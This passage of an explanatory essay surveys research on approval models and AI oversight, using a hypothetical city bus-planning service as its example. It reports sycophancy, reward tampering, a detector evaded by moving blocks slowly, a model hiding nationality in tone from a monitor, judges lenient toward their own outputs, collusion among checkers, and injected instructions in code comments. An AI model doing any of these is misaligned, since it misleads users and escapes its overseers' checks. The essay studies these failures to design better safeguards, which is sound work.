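The researchers chose settings in which harmful replies earned better ratings, and they call the rule in the smoking example unrealistic. The experiment therefore shows what this kind of training does when some users rate harmful replies higher. It doesn't measure how many real users do this, though it seems safe to assume that some do.

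### Models that agree too readily

Sycophancy, a language model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them at the expense of accuracy, is a milder form of the same problem. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a public version of GPT-4o after widespread complaints that it agreed with almost anything.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reports a finding by Cheng and colleagues that AI systems giving advice about personal relationships endorsed users' actions more often than people did, even when those actions were unsafe or unethical. *Pander Score* (2026) cites a study in *Nature* that found that training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) cites a paper in *Science* by Cheng and colleagues, which concludes that sycophantic AI makes people less inclined towards prosocial behaviour and more dependent on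 the AI. If so, a system that agrees with users also changes them, and those who come to depend on it will probably keep rating it well.

In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models*, Jittham (2026) asked six models whether each of 200 hotel reviews was genuine or fake, then told them they were wrong. The models changed their answers in 15.5 to 34 per cent of cases, and gave up a correct answer about three times as often as they corrected a wrong one. Asking only "Are you sure?" changed 4 to 11 per cent of answers. These figures are rough, since the paper reports an average fall in accuracy of 6.3 points but its own counts of changed answers imply about 13. The models, which include GPT-4.1 and o3, are also no longer current.

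A city that used a general chatbot as its approval model would have a related problem. A councillor who asks "residents will like this, won't they?" may get a prediction biased toward the answer they want. It would be safer to give the model only the plan, without indicating who drew it or who wants it.

### Advice that gains from being accepted

Drexler covers a close relative of this problem in his report for the Future of Humanity Institute. He considers an AI system that only gives advice, which some people had thought safer than one that acts. If developers optimize the advice for results in the world, he argues, they also optimize it to be persuasive, because advice that nobody follows produces no results. Such a system would shade its estimates of costs and risks until clients made the supposedly best choice. Drexler makes the argument in words, but it is easy to write as a formula:

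advice for results = P(accept | advice) × value if accepted + P(reject | advice) × value if rejected

His alternative drops the probabilities:

advice given acceptance = value if accepted

Suppose a network would save the average passenger ten minutes and rejecting it would save nothing. If the report is frank, the council has a 50 per cent chance of accepting the network, so the proposal is worth 5 under the first objective. A glossy report that leaves out the risks raises the chance to 90 per cent and the value to 9. Under the second objective the proposal is worth 10 with either report, so the glossy one has no advantage. The first objective also favours less ambitious plans. A network that saves six minutes and has a 95 per cent chance of acceptance is worth 5.7, compared with 5 for the better network with a frank report.

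Scoring a plan by its average value among clients who accept it can reward discouraging reports if acceptance reveals something about the client. Suppose the ten-minute network works only in cities that can hire enough drivers and delays passengers by ten minutes everywhere else. Only well-staffed cities would accept the plan after a discouraging report, so its average value among accepting cities would be higher than after a frank report. To avoid this, developers can score each plan as if the client's decision to adopt it revealed nothing about the client.

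Drexler doesn't think his alternative removes manipulation from the market. If developers compete and measure success by demand for their systems' advice, the most appealing advice is the most successful. He compares such advice to news stories that attract attention by being false. He expects the leading concern to be people who use AI to deceive for profit and power, and thinks effective countermeasures will need AI too.

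### How an approval score brings the incentive back

Drexler doesn't connect this argument to his approval model, but it applies directly. Suppose the bus service follows his advice about acceptance and then adds predicted approval to its score:

score = value if adopted + w × P(approve | description)

The second term, like P(accept | advice), which he had just removed, rewards the service for wording that makes the plan seem more attractive than it is. With w at 0.1 minutes per percentage point, a frank description that 50 per cent of residents would approve of scores 10 + 5, or 15, and a glossy one that 90 per cent would approve of scores 10 + 9, or 19. The service gains from the glossy wording even though residents aren't the council and predicted approval doesn't make anyone accept the plan.

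The planner gains less if something else writes the description. A separate service could read the timetable and report the facts that matter to residents, such as when the last bus leaves and which fares go up. The planner could then raise its score only by changing the network. Developers would have to reward the describing service for accuracy and never for approval. They could test it by having residents read a description and answer factual questions, then checking the answers against the timetable.

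This weakens the incentive without removing it, because the planner still gains from any harm that the describing service overlooks.

### Rating one action while taking another

Suppose that a service must choose between holding an honest consultation and sending out a slanted leaflet. Beforehand, residents would rate the consultation 80 and the leaflet 50. But the leaflet would put them in such a good mood that they would add 60 points to anything they rated afterwards. In ordinary training, residents rate an action after the service has taken it, so the leaflet would get 110 and training would favor it over the consultation.

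Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, solve this with a small change. At each step the system draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one of them and asks people to rate the other, and training uses only that rating:

observed rating = true rating of the action asked about + shift caused by the action taken

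If the service sends the leaflet half the time, the average shift is 30 whichever action it asks about. The consultation gets 110 on average and the leaflet 80, so the true difference of 30 survives. In training, each rating is multiplied by ∇ log π(k), the direction of change that makes the action asked about, k, more likely. The average update is then

E[(rating + shift) × ∇ log π(k)] = E[rating × ∇ log π(k)] + E[shift] × E[∇ log π(k)]

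Here "rating" means the true rating. The last factor is zero because the actions' probabilities always add up to one, so the shift has no effect on average.

Researchers tested this in a simulated 3D world where a system collected apples. The distance between two blocks recorded the system's rating, and the system could push the blocks.

| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
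| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| True rewards that no block could alter | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came from using approval, even without decoupling, because the versions that use approval try to raise only their next rating. Decoupling then reduced tampering to the level of a system that gained nothing from tampering. The detector had caught every case of tampering by a previously unseen ordinary system, but the system trained against it learned to move each block a little at a time and tampered undetected in 46 per cent of episodes. The approval signal came from a network trained on the true rewards, so the experiment doesn't test overseers who make mistakes.

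The proof also requires the shift to be the same for every action people might rate. It fails for what the researchers call self-aggrandizing actions, which specifically raise their own ratings. Suppose the leaflet praises leaflets, so that the extra 60 points go only to leaflets. If the service sends one a tenth of the time, the leaflet's average rating is 50 + 6, or 56, and honest consultation is still rated higher. If it sends one more than half the time, the leaflet's average rises above consultation's 80. This fits the researchers' suggestion that the method may still work while such actions are rare. But persuasion normally favours something in particular, so a city couldn't rely on the proof alone.

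### Scoring the future with today's model

A service that plans across many months might try to influence which approval model scores it later. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse a remedy that they call current-reward-function optimization. An ordinary system adds up the rewards it will receive, each from the reward function installed at the time. A current-reward system uses today's function for every future step:

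ordinary: Σ R(state at t; function installed at t)

current: Σ R(state at t; function installed now)

If a system scores future outcomes with its current reward function, installing a more generous function later adds nothing to that score. This alone does not determine whether the system accepts correction. In one example, a robot in a small grid world should collect diamonds, but its reward function wrongly favours rocks. The user corrects the function if the robot walks past, and the robot can also change it directly by stepping on certain tiles. An ordinary system sets the function to reward both rocks and diamonds, then collects everything.

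A current-reward system that collects rocks will avoid the user if it foresees that a corrected version of itself would stop, much like the planner that resists a replacement approval model. A system that plans as if its present reward function would control all its later actions has no reason to avoid the user, so it walks past, the user corrects it, and it ends up collecting diamonds. A bus service built the second way would plan each month as if that month's approval model were permanent, then accept whichever model arrives next. The drawback is that it also wouldn't protect its model from accidental damage.

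The remedy assumes that the reward function doesn't itself affect the world and that its scores depend only on what happens in the world. It also doesn't stop the system from using presentation to mislead the function about the state of the world, which Everitt and colleagues treat as a problem that needs a separate solution.

They also describe a way to update the model without rewarding influence. The system aims for the scores the model would have given if the system had always followed a fixed, harmless policy. A city could estimate these scores by leaving some districts out of the leaflet campaign. If approval of bus lanes rose by 10 points in those districts and by 25 where the leaflets went, the retrained model would include only the 10-point rise. This is probably a better solution than simply freezing or updating the model, because the model keeps up with changes that would have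 happened anyway. The estimate is imperfect because people in different districts talk to one another. The system may also ignore a real correction that people would not have made under the harmless policy.

### Rewarding foresight

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tested the training method that rewards each step by an overseer's judgement of where it will lead. Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses the action with the highest

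reward now + expected sum of later rewards

while MONA uses

reward now + overseer's estimate of how much the action helps later

In the first MONA experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a programming task and then wrote a program to pass them. The reward for the first step depended on whether the tests were correct, but not on how thorough they were. Ordinary training produced correct but very easy tests and programs that passed them without solving the task. Over ten runs, MONA had lower measured rewards than ordinary training but did better on thorough held-out tests. The researchers had prompted the model to act as a bad programmer so that it had room to improve, which may have affected what it learned.

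In the second experiment, a model summarized a loan application without stating the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the summary alone. The right decision matched the applicant's cash flow 70 per cent of the time and nationality 100 per cent of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality, and penalties stayed below 0.002 out of 1 under both ordinary training and MONA. Yet the ordinary system scored higher than was possible without information about nationality, because it had learned to hide that information in the tone of the summary. It described the same income and expenses more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. MONA's decisions didn't change in any of five runs when the researchers swapped the nationality.

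The third experiment used a simple grid in which a system earned 1 point for pushing a box into a hole and lost 0.01 for every step. A camera ended the game when it detected a box going in. Systems that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera with one box and then push in both. MONA, which looks one step ahead, pushed in one box as intended.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA removes a system's incentive to control later states and rewards, but not its incentive to influence the present rating, for example by convincing the rater that an action will turn out well. This is easier if the system is allowed to explain its action before the rating. They say MONA can't solve sycophancy, and they don't recommend it for today's systems, whose failures people can still mostly notice and correct.

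### Where the foresight comes from

The protection depends on how the overseer forms the rating. Farquhar and colleagues give six ways, roughly from safest to least safe.

| The overseer | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| predicts how they would finish the job themselves | Turns down plans the overseer couldn't carry out |
| predicts how useful the step is if the system carries on | Turns down good steps the overseer doesn't understand |
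| asks a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | The predictor may foresee a trick and allow for it without mentioning it |
| finishes the job themselves in a simulator | The system can nudge them into completing a trick |
| lets an AI system finish it in a simulator | Close to ordinary training |
| watches the whole job happen for real | The same as ordinary training |

They expect the second way to be right in many cases and used it in their main experiments. When they instead let a frozen model finish the loan task and used its result as the approval, the system again learned to hint at the hidden nationality, writing summaries whose tone swayed the frozen model. Separate describing services could have the same problem, because a component that nobody retrains can still respond to hints in what it reads.

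An approval model could resemble different rows of this table, depending on its training data. A model trained on people's judgements of plans before they went ahead is close to the second row, while one trained on how satisfied residents were a year later is more like the prediction market. Such a model may have learned that satisfaction tends to follow leaflet campaigns, and it would then reward leaflets that nobody had approved of.

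That is awkward for a city, because residents' opinions after a year with a new network are often more informative than their first reactions. Liang and colleagues proposed in 2025 to reduce sycophancy by showing raters simulated consequences before they judge. Farquhar and colleagues object that this makes multi-step tricks possible again, and would reduce sycophancy by other means. A city could train the approval model on judgements made in advance and use residents' later views to check whether its predictions were accurate, with people deciding what to change.

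## Can the approval model stay separate when one general model does many jobs?

Drexler's 2019 report described the approval model and the services that consult it as distinct components. Developers today often use one large language model to plan, act and judge. They can still separate the approval model from the planner in several useful ways, mostly with little extra effort. The hardest part is keeping the two from making the same mistakes, because models built on the same base tend to get the same things wrong. Models from rival companies also share mistakes, though to a lesser extent.

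### One base model for many services

*Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, an essay posted online in 2023, objects that Drexler's report neglected foundation models, which developers train once on very broad data and then adapt to particular tasks. The essay's writer had understood the report to mean that developers would train a new model for each task in the economy. That might make sense when training takes little computation, as it mostly did in 2018, but it is extremely wasteful when a model needs 10²⁵ calculations of training to perform adequately.

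In the essay's hypothetical example, automating each task separately costs $1 trillion, so companies automate slowly, starting with the most profitable tasks. If a general model instead costs $999 billion and adapting it to each task costs $1 billion, automating the first task still costs $1 trillion, but each later task costs only $1 billion. Most of the important AI systems would then be modified versions of a few base models. A problem in a base model could spread to services throughout the economy, though the writer thinks this risk is partly offset because a few developers are easier to control than many.

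In the bus example, the design service and the approval model that checks its drafts would probably share a base model. By the essay's figures, an approval model with its own base would cost $1 trillion instead of $1 billion. No city would pay that, but a city could rent a model from a second company that has already paid for its own base.

Drexler reassessed his report in the same year. He had expected specialized systems to provide specialized services, but language models translate, summarize, answer medical questions and write code using a single technology. He conceded that this "significantly (but not decisively)" undercut his argument that a general agent would be more complex than a set of services, and that general agents might be easier to develop than he had thought. But he also noted that developers could easily adapt a general model to a narrow role, and that the adapted version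 was often cheaper and more reliable. A service can therefore still be distinct because of its task, even if it shares an underlying model with many others.

Readers of the essay disagreed about how distinct such services are. One argued that all copies of ChatGPT share the same memories and largely the same values, so they would act more like one agent than like Drexler's economy of services. The essay's writer replied that a model's values can vary with its prompt and that GPT-4 was still a bounded service. Another reader recalled Drexler saying he could easily imagine the whole ecosystem on one floor of DeepMind's building.

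Prompts make a difference, but probably a limited one. A developer can instruct one copy to draw bus routes and another to check them for harm to residents. But if both copies wrongly assume that hospital shifts start at seven, the first will cut the 5.40 bus and the second will not flag the cut, unless somebody knows to put the right shift times in the prompt.

### Six kinds of separation

The approval model can be separate from the planner in at least six respects, and each protects against something different.

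| What is separate | What this protects against | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, the numbers a model learns in training | Training the planner also changes the approval model's judgements | Both models learned the same mistake from the same data |
| Training data | One faulty source misleads both models | Many sources contain the same mistake |
| Inputs | The planner's explanations persuade the approval model | The harm isn't visible in the inputs that remain |
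| Memory between queries | The two models become lenient towards each other over many drafts | The planner remembers which drafts failed |
| Owner | A supplier loosens the approval model so that its planner looks better | Both owners build on the same base model |
| Schedule of updates | One bad update affects both models at once | The approval model goes out of date |

A developer can separate the approval model in some ways but not others. Suppose a supplier uses one model to design a transport network and then, in a new conversation that contains only the timetable, to predict residents' approval. The two runs have separate inputs but share weights. If the supplier then trains the model for months to shorten journeys, the model may come to treat sparse evening services as normal in both roles.

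Separate owners can also give less protection than they seem to. A city might buy its planner from one company and its approval model from another, and later learn that both companies adapted the same base model. The city should ask both suppliers which base model they use.

Updating the approval model on a separate schedule also makes changes in its scores easier to explain. If it stays the same when a new planner arrives, any change in the scores comes from the planner's drafts. If both change in the same week, nobody can tell whether the drafts have improved or the approval model now gives higher scores to similar work.

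### Judging in the same conversation

Separate inputs are easy to provide and make a surprisingly large difference. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, had ten models rate actions such as software changes, responses to scam emails and leaks of confidential documents. Models tended to rate the same action as safer or more correct when it appeared as part of their own earlier output than when a user submitted it for review in a new conversation.

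The researchers checked the ratings of software changes by testing whether the code worked. In a new conversation, the model rated a working change above a broken one about 99 per cent of the time. This fell to 92 per cent when the model rated the code later in the conversation where it had written it, and to 89 per cent when it wrote and rated the code in a single response. The bias mostly raised the ratings of broken code. In another test, the researchers planted malicious instructions in code comments, and the bias made a model five times as likely to approve a change that had followed them. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a leak of confidential documents at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but at 0 in the conversation where the leak occurred.

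The bias was strongest for actions the model had just produced, and much weaker or absent for actions by other models or people. Simply telling a model that it had written something had little effect, and letting it reason more did not consistently help.

This weakens one of Drexler's arguments for a separate model, that developers can test it alone. A supplier could test an approval model on ten thousand old planning disputes, get excellent results, and then run it inside the planner's own conversation, where it is more lenient. Khullar and colleagues warn that tests on fixed examples can make a checking model look more reliable than it is in use. The supplier can easily fix this by starting a new conversation for every draft.

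### Judges that favour their own outputs

A new conversation may not remove self-preference, a model's tendency to rate its own outputs above those of other models. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) linked this tendency to GPT-4's ability to recognize text it had written. The effect varies greatly between models. *UDA* (2025) reported a range from −38 to +90 per cent on one set of questions, so some judges underrated their own answers. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested judges that handle images as well as text and found self-preference in all of them. Models in one family also favoured each other's outputs in nine of twelve pairings.

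These figures are hard to interpret because a strong model that prefers its own answers to a weak model's may be right. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compares a judge's scores with trusted judgements of the same answers.

Even that comparison can mislead, as Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) showed in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*. A judge that answered a question wrongly probably finds it hard, and may choose between two answers almost at random. It would then pick its own wrong answer about half the time, which looks like favouritism. The researchers replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. They counted as self-preference only how much more often the judge chose its own wrong answer than the replacement.

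They applied this to the designs of four earlier papers, using 16 models and nine datasets. On average, the judges' uncertainty accounted for 89.6 per cent of the self-preference that the original methods measured, and about half of the results were no longer statistically significant. For example, on open-ended questions, the smallest Qwen2.5 model chose its own answer 50 per cent of the time when that answer was worse, but it chose other models' worse answers just as often. The remaining effect was larger in bigger models of that family, at 5 percentage points for the model with 7 billion parameters and 12 for the one with 32 billion. The early reports therefore exaggerated the bias, but some of it remains, and it may be worse in the larger models that people would most want as judges.

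A city would notice this mainly if it compared planners from several companies, because an approval model might favour the planner from its own model family. If all 4,000 drafts came from the same planner, the bias would raise their scores by similar amounts. The ranking would stay about the same, but more bad drafts would get past a veto.

### Models that make the same mistakes

Two models can also make the same mistakes without either favouring the other. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions that both got wrong.

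| Dataset | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected if they chose wrong answers at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Some of this agreement is unsurprising, since a tempting wrong answer can mislead any model. But on the Hugging Face questions, two models from the same company agreed about 7 percentage points more often than other pairs, and two with the same architecture about 8 points more. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Buying the approval model from a second company therefore removes only a small part of the agreement.

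Kim and colleagues also used some of the models to judge the others' answers. When a judge got a question wrong, it marked the same wrong answer as correct if another model gave it. Each judge therefore overestimated the accuracy of models less accurate than itself, and some judges did so especially for models from their own company. Each judge also underestimated the accuracy of models better than itself, because it marked their correct answers as wrong on questions it got wrong itself.

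Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity in a way that allows for accuracy, since two very accurate models will agree often even if their mistakes are unrelated:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 80 per cent of four-option questions correctly. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would agree 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 × 1/3 of the time, or 65 per cent. If they agree 80 per cent of the time instead, their similarity is 0.15/0.35, or about 0.42. The full measure also accounts for the probability each model gives to each option.

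The researchers then had nine judges mark written answers from 39 models as right or wrong, without access to the correct answers. Judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for the models' accuracy, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71 per cent of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67 per cent of a large Llama model's. But on multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small Qwen model scored 41 per cent and the Llama model scored 51 per cent.

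Goel and colleagues found that, across 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when comparing only models from different developers. They caution that this is a correlation, because nobody knows how to make a model less similar to others without also making it less capable. Both studies also mostly cover questions with a correct answer, and predicting approval is a different kind of task. But AI models make correlated errors about everyday social norms too, so a planner and an approval model would probably misjudge some of the same things.

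### Collusion and shared mistakes

In section 20 of his report for the Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler asks whether several very capable AI systems could check one another's answers or would collude to deceive people. He lists conditions that make collusion easier or harder.

| Easier | Harder |
|---|---|
| Few systems | Many systems |
| Collusion works even if some refuse | One refusal spoils it |
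| Similar histories and goals | Different histories, opposed goals |
| Repeated decisions that all can observe | Single decisions, mostly unobserved |
| All of them know these circumstances | They lack much of this knowledge |

Drexler argues that developers have good engineering reasons to choose the right-hand column anyway. They want several systems to propose answers and varied critics to look for faults. They can run fixed copies that have no memory of earlier cases, and give each one only the information its task requires. He concludes that adding components can make the whole system safer, even if nobody trusts any one of them.

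A city with a single base model could still arrange most of this. It could start a new conversation for each review, hide which system drew the network and require several approval models to pass each draft. Different histories are much harder to arrange, because copies of one model have almost the same history. Drexler wrote in 2023 that developers can make language models diverse through training and prompting, and that communication between models and persistent memory are optional. He gave no measurements of how much diversity this produces.

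These precautions work against collusion because colluding systems have to rely on each other to cooperate, but systems can share a mistake without cooperating. Suppose that 100 of the planner's 1,000 drafts contain a harm that the planner overlooked. An approval model that independently misses a tenth of such harms lets 10 of these drafts through. If it shares the planner's false beliefs in half of the cases, it misses those 50 and a tenth of the rest, or 55. Nine more copies with the same beliefs would still let at least 50 through, however well the city prevented them from communicating, because catching those 50 requires a model with different beliefs.

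An ordinary test might not reveal the problem. If developers tested this approval model on harmful networks drawn by people, it might catch 90 per cent of them and look as good as an independent one. They would need to test it on harms the planner had overlooked, so people would have to find some of those harms first.

### Reasons to merge, and reasons not to

Companies have several reasons to build the approval model into the planner. Checking each draft with a separate model takes time and money. At two seconds each, checking a million drafts one after another would take 23 days. A planner that could itself predict what residents dislike would avoid making many bad drafts. The supplier would have only one model to train, test and update. Customers also buy automated services partly so that they don't have to supervise them, and a planner that approves its own work rarely interrupts anyone.

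The case for a separate approval model is that it is easier to audit, reuse and replace. With a separate model, the city can record every score and submit its own test cases without running the planner. The same model can serve the departments for buses, parks and housing, so a correction from one benefits all three. Developers can also replace it without changing how the planner draws routes. With a merged model, they would have to retrain the whole system and then check that it could still design a bus network.

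When every department reuses the same approval model, a single mistake affects them all. Kim and colleagues simulated employers that each interviewed the quarter of applicants their model rated highest. If 20 employers chose independently at random, about 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interviews. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 per cent got none, though some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for the job. Similarly, if one approval model wrongly gives a type of bus route a low score, that type might never appear in any city's options, even if the cities use different models.

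Choosing a model only because it is different would be a mistake. In the same simulations, employers collectively hired the best applicants when they used each company's latest model, even though those models were more alike than randomly selected ones. An approval model from another company may be a good second check even if it is slightly less accurate, but not if it is bad.

A planner could also use its built-in predictions while it drafts and send only the finished drafts to a separate model. That would remove most of the delay. The city would still have an independent record of the drafts that councillors might see, though not of those the planner had discarded.

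### What developers have built

In 2025 and 2026, some deployed systems checked their own work and others used a separate checker. Khullar and colleagues describe coding agents that review their own changes and assistants that decide whether their own proposed actions are safe. Claude Code has had a separate checker since 24 March 2026, as Willison (2026) reported in *Auto mode for Claude Code*.

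The checker runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and judges the agent's actions against the user's messages. It does not see the agent's own comments. Anthropic also withholds the results that the agent's tools return, because web pages and files can contain hostile instructions. In Anthropic's tests, the checker missed more actions that went beyond what the user wanted when it also received the comments and results. It missed the fewest when it received only the actions, but it then blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

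Speed and cost still influenced the design. Reading files and editing them within the project don't go through the checker. All other actions go to a quick first stage that answers only yes or no. It wrongly blocks 8.5 per cent of ordinary actions and misses 6.6 per cent of those that go too far. Actions it flags go to a second stage, which reasons before it decides. This reduces wrongful blocks to 0.4 per cent but raises misses to 17 per cent. Anthropic accepted more misses in return for far fewer interruptions.

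Delegation can undo the separation of inputs. When the agent gives part of its work to a second agent, the first agent's instructions take the place of the user's messages, so anything it asks for looks authorized. The checker therefore also examines each task when the agent delegates it. Drexler's services would have the same problem, because they would often be clients of one another. If a bus-planning service used a leaflet-writing service, an approval model that saw only that exchange would mistake the planning service's requests for the council's.

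Claude Code's checker doesn't see the agent's comments, but it comes from the same company and family of models as the agent. The two may therefore share the checker's most common mistake, which is to read more consent into a user's words than the user gave. For example, a user who says "Clean up the PR" hasn't authorized the agent to overwrite the history of shared code. An agent that does so has presumably misread the request in the same way as a checker that approves it. If so, hiding the agent's comments from the checker would not prevent such mistakes. Anthropic could test this by giving the 52 test cases to another company's checker and counting how many of the same ones it missed.
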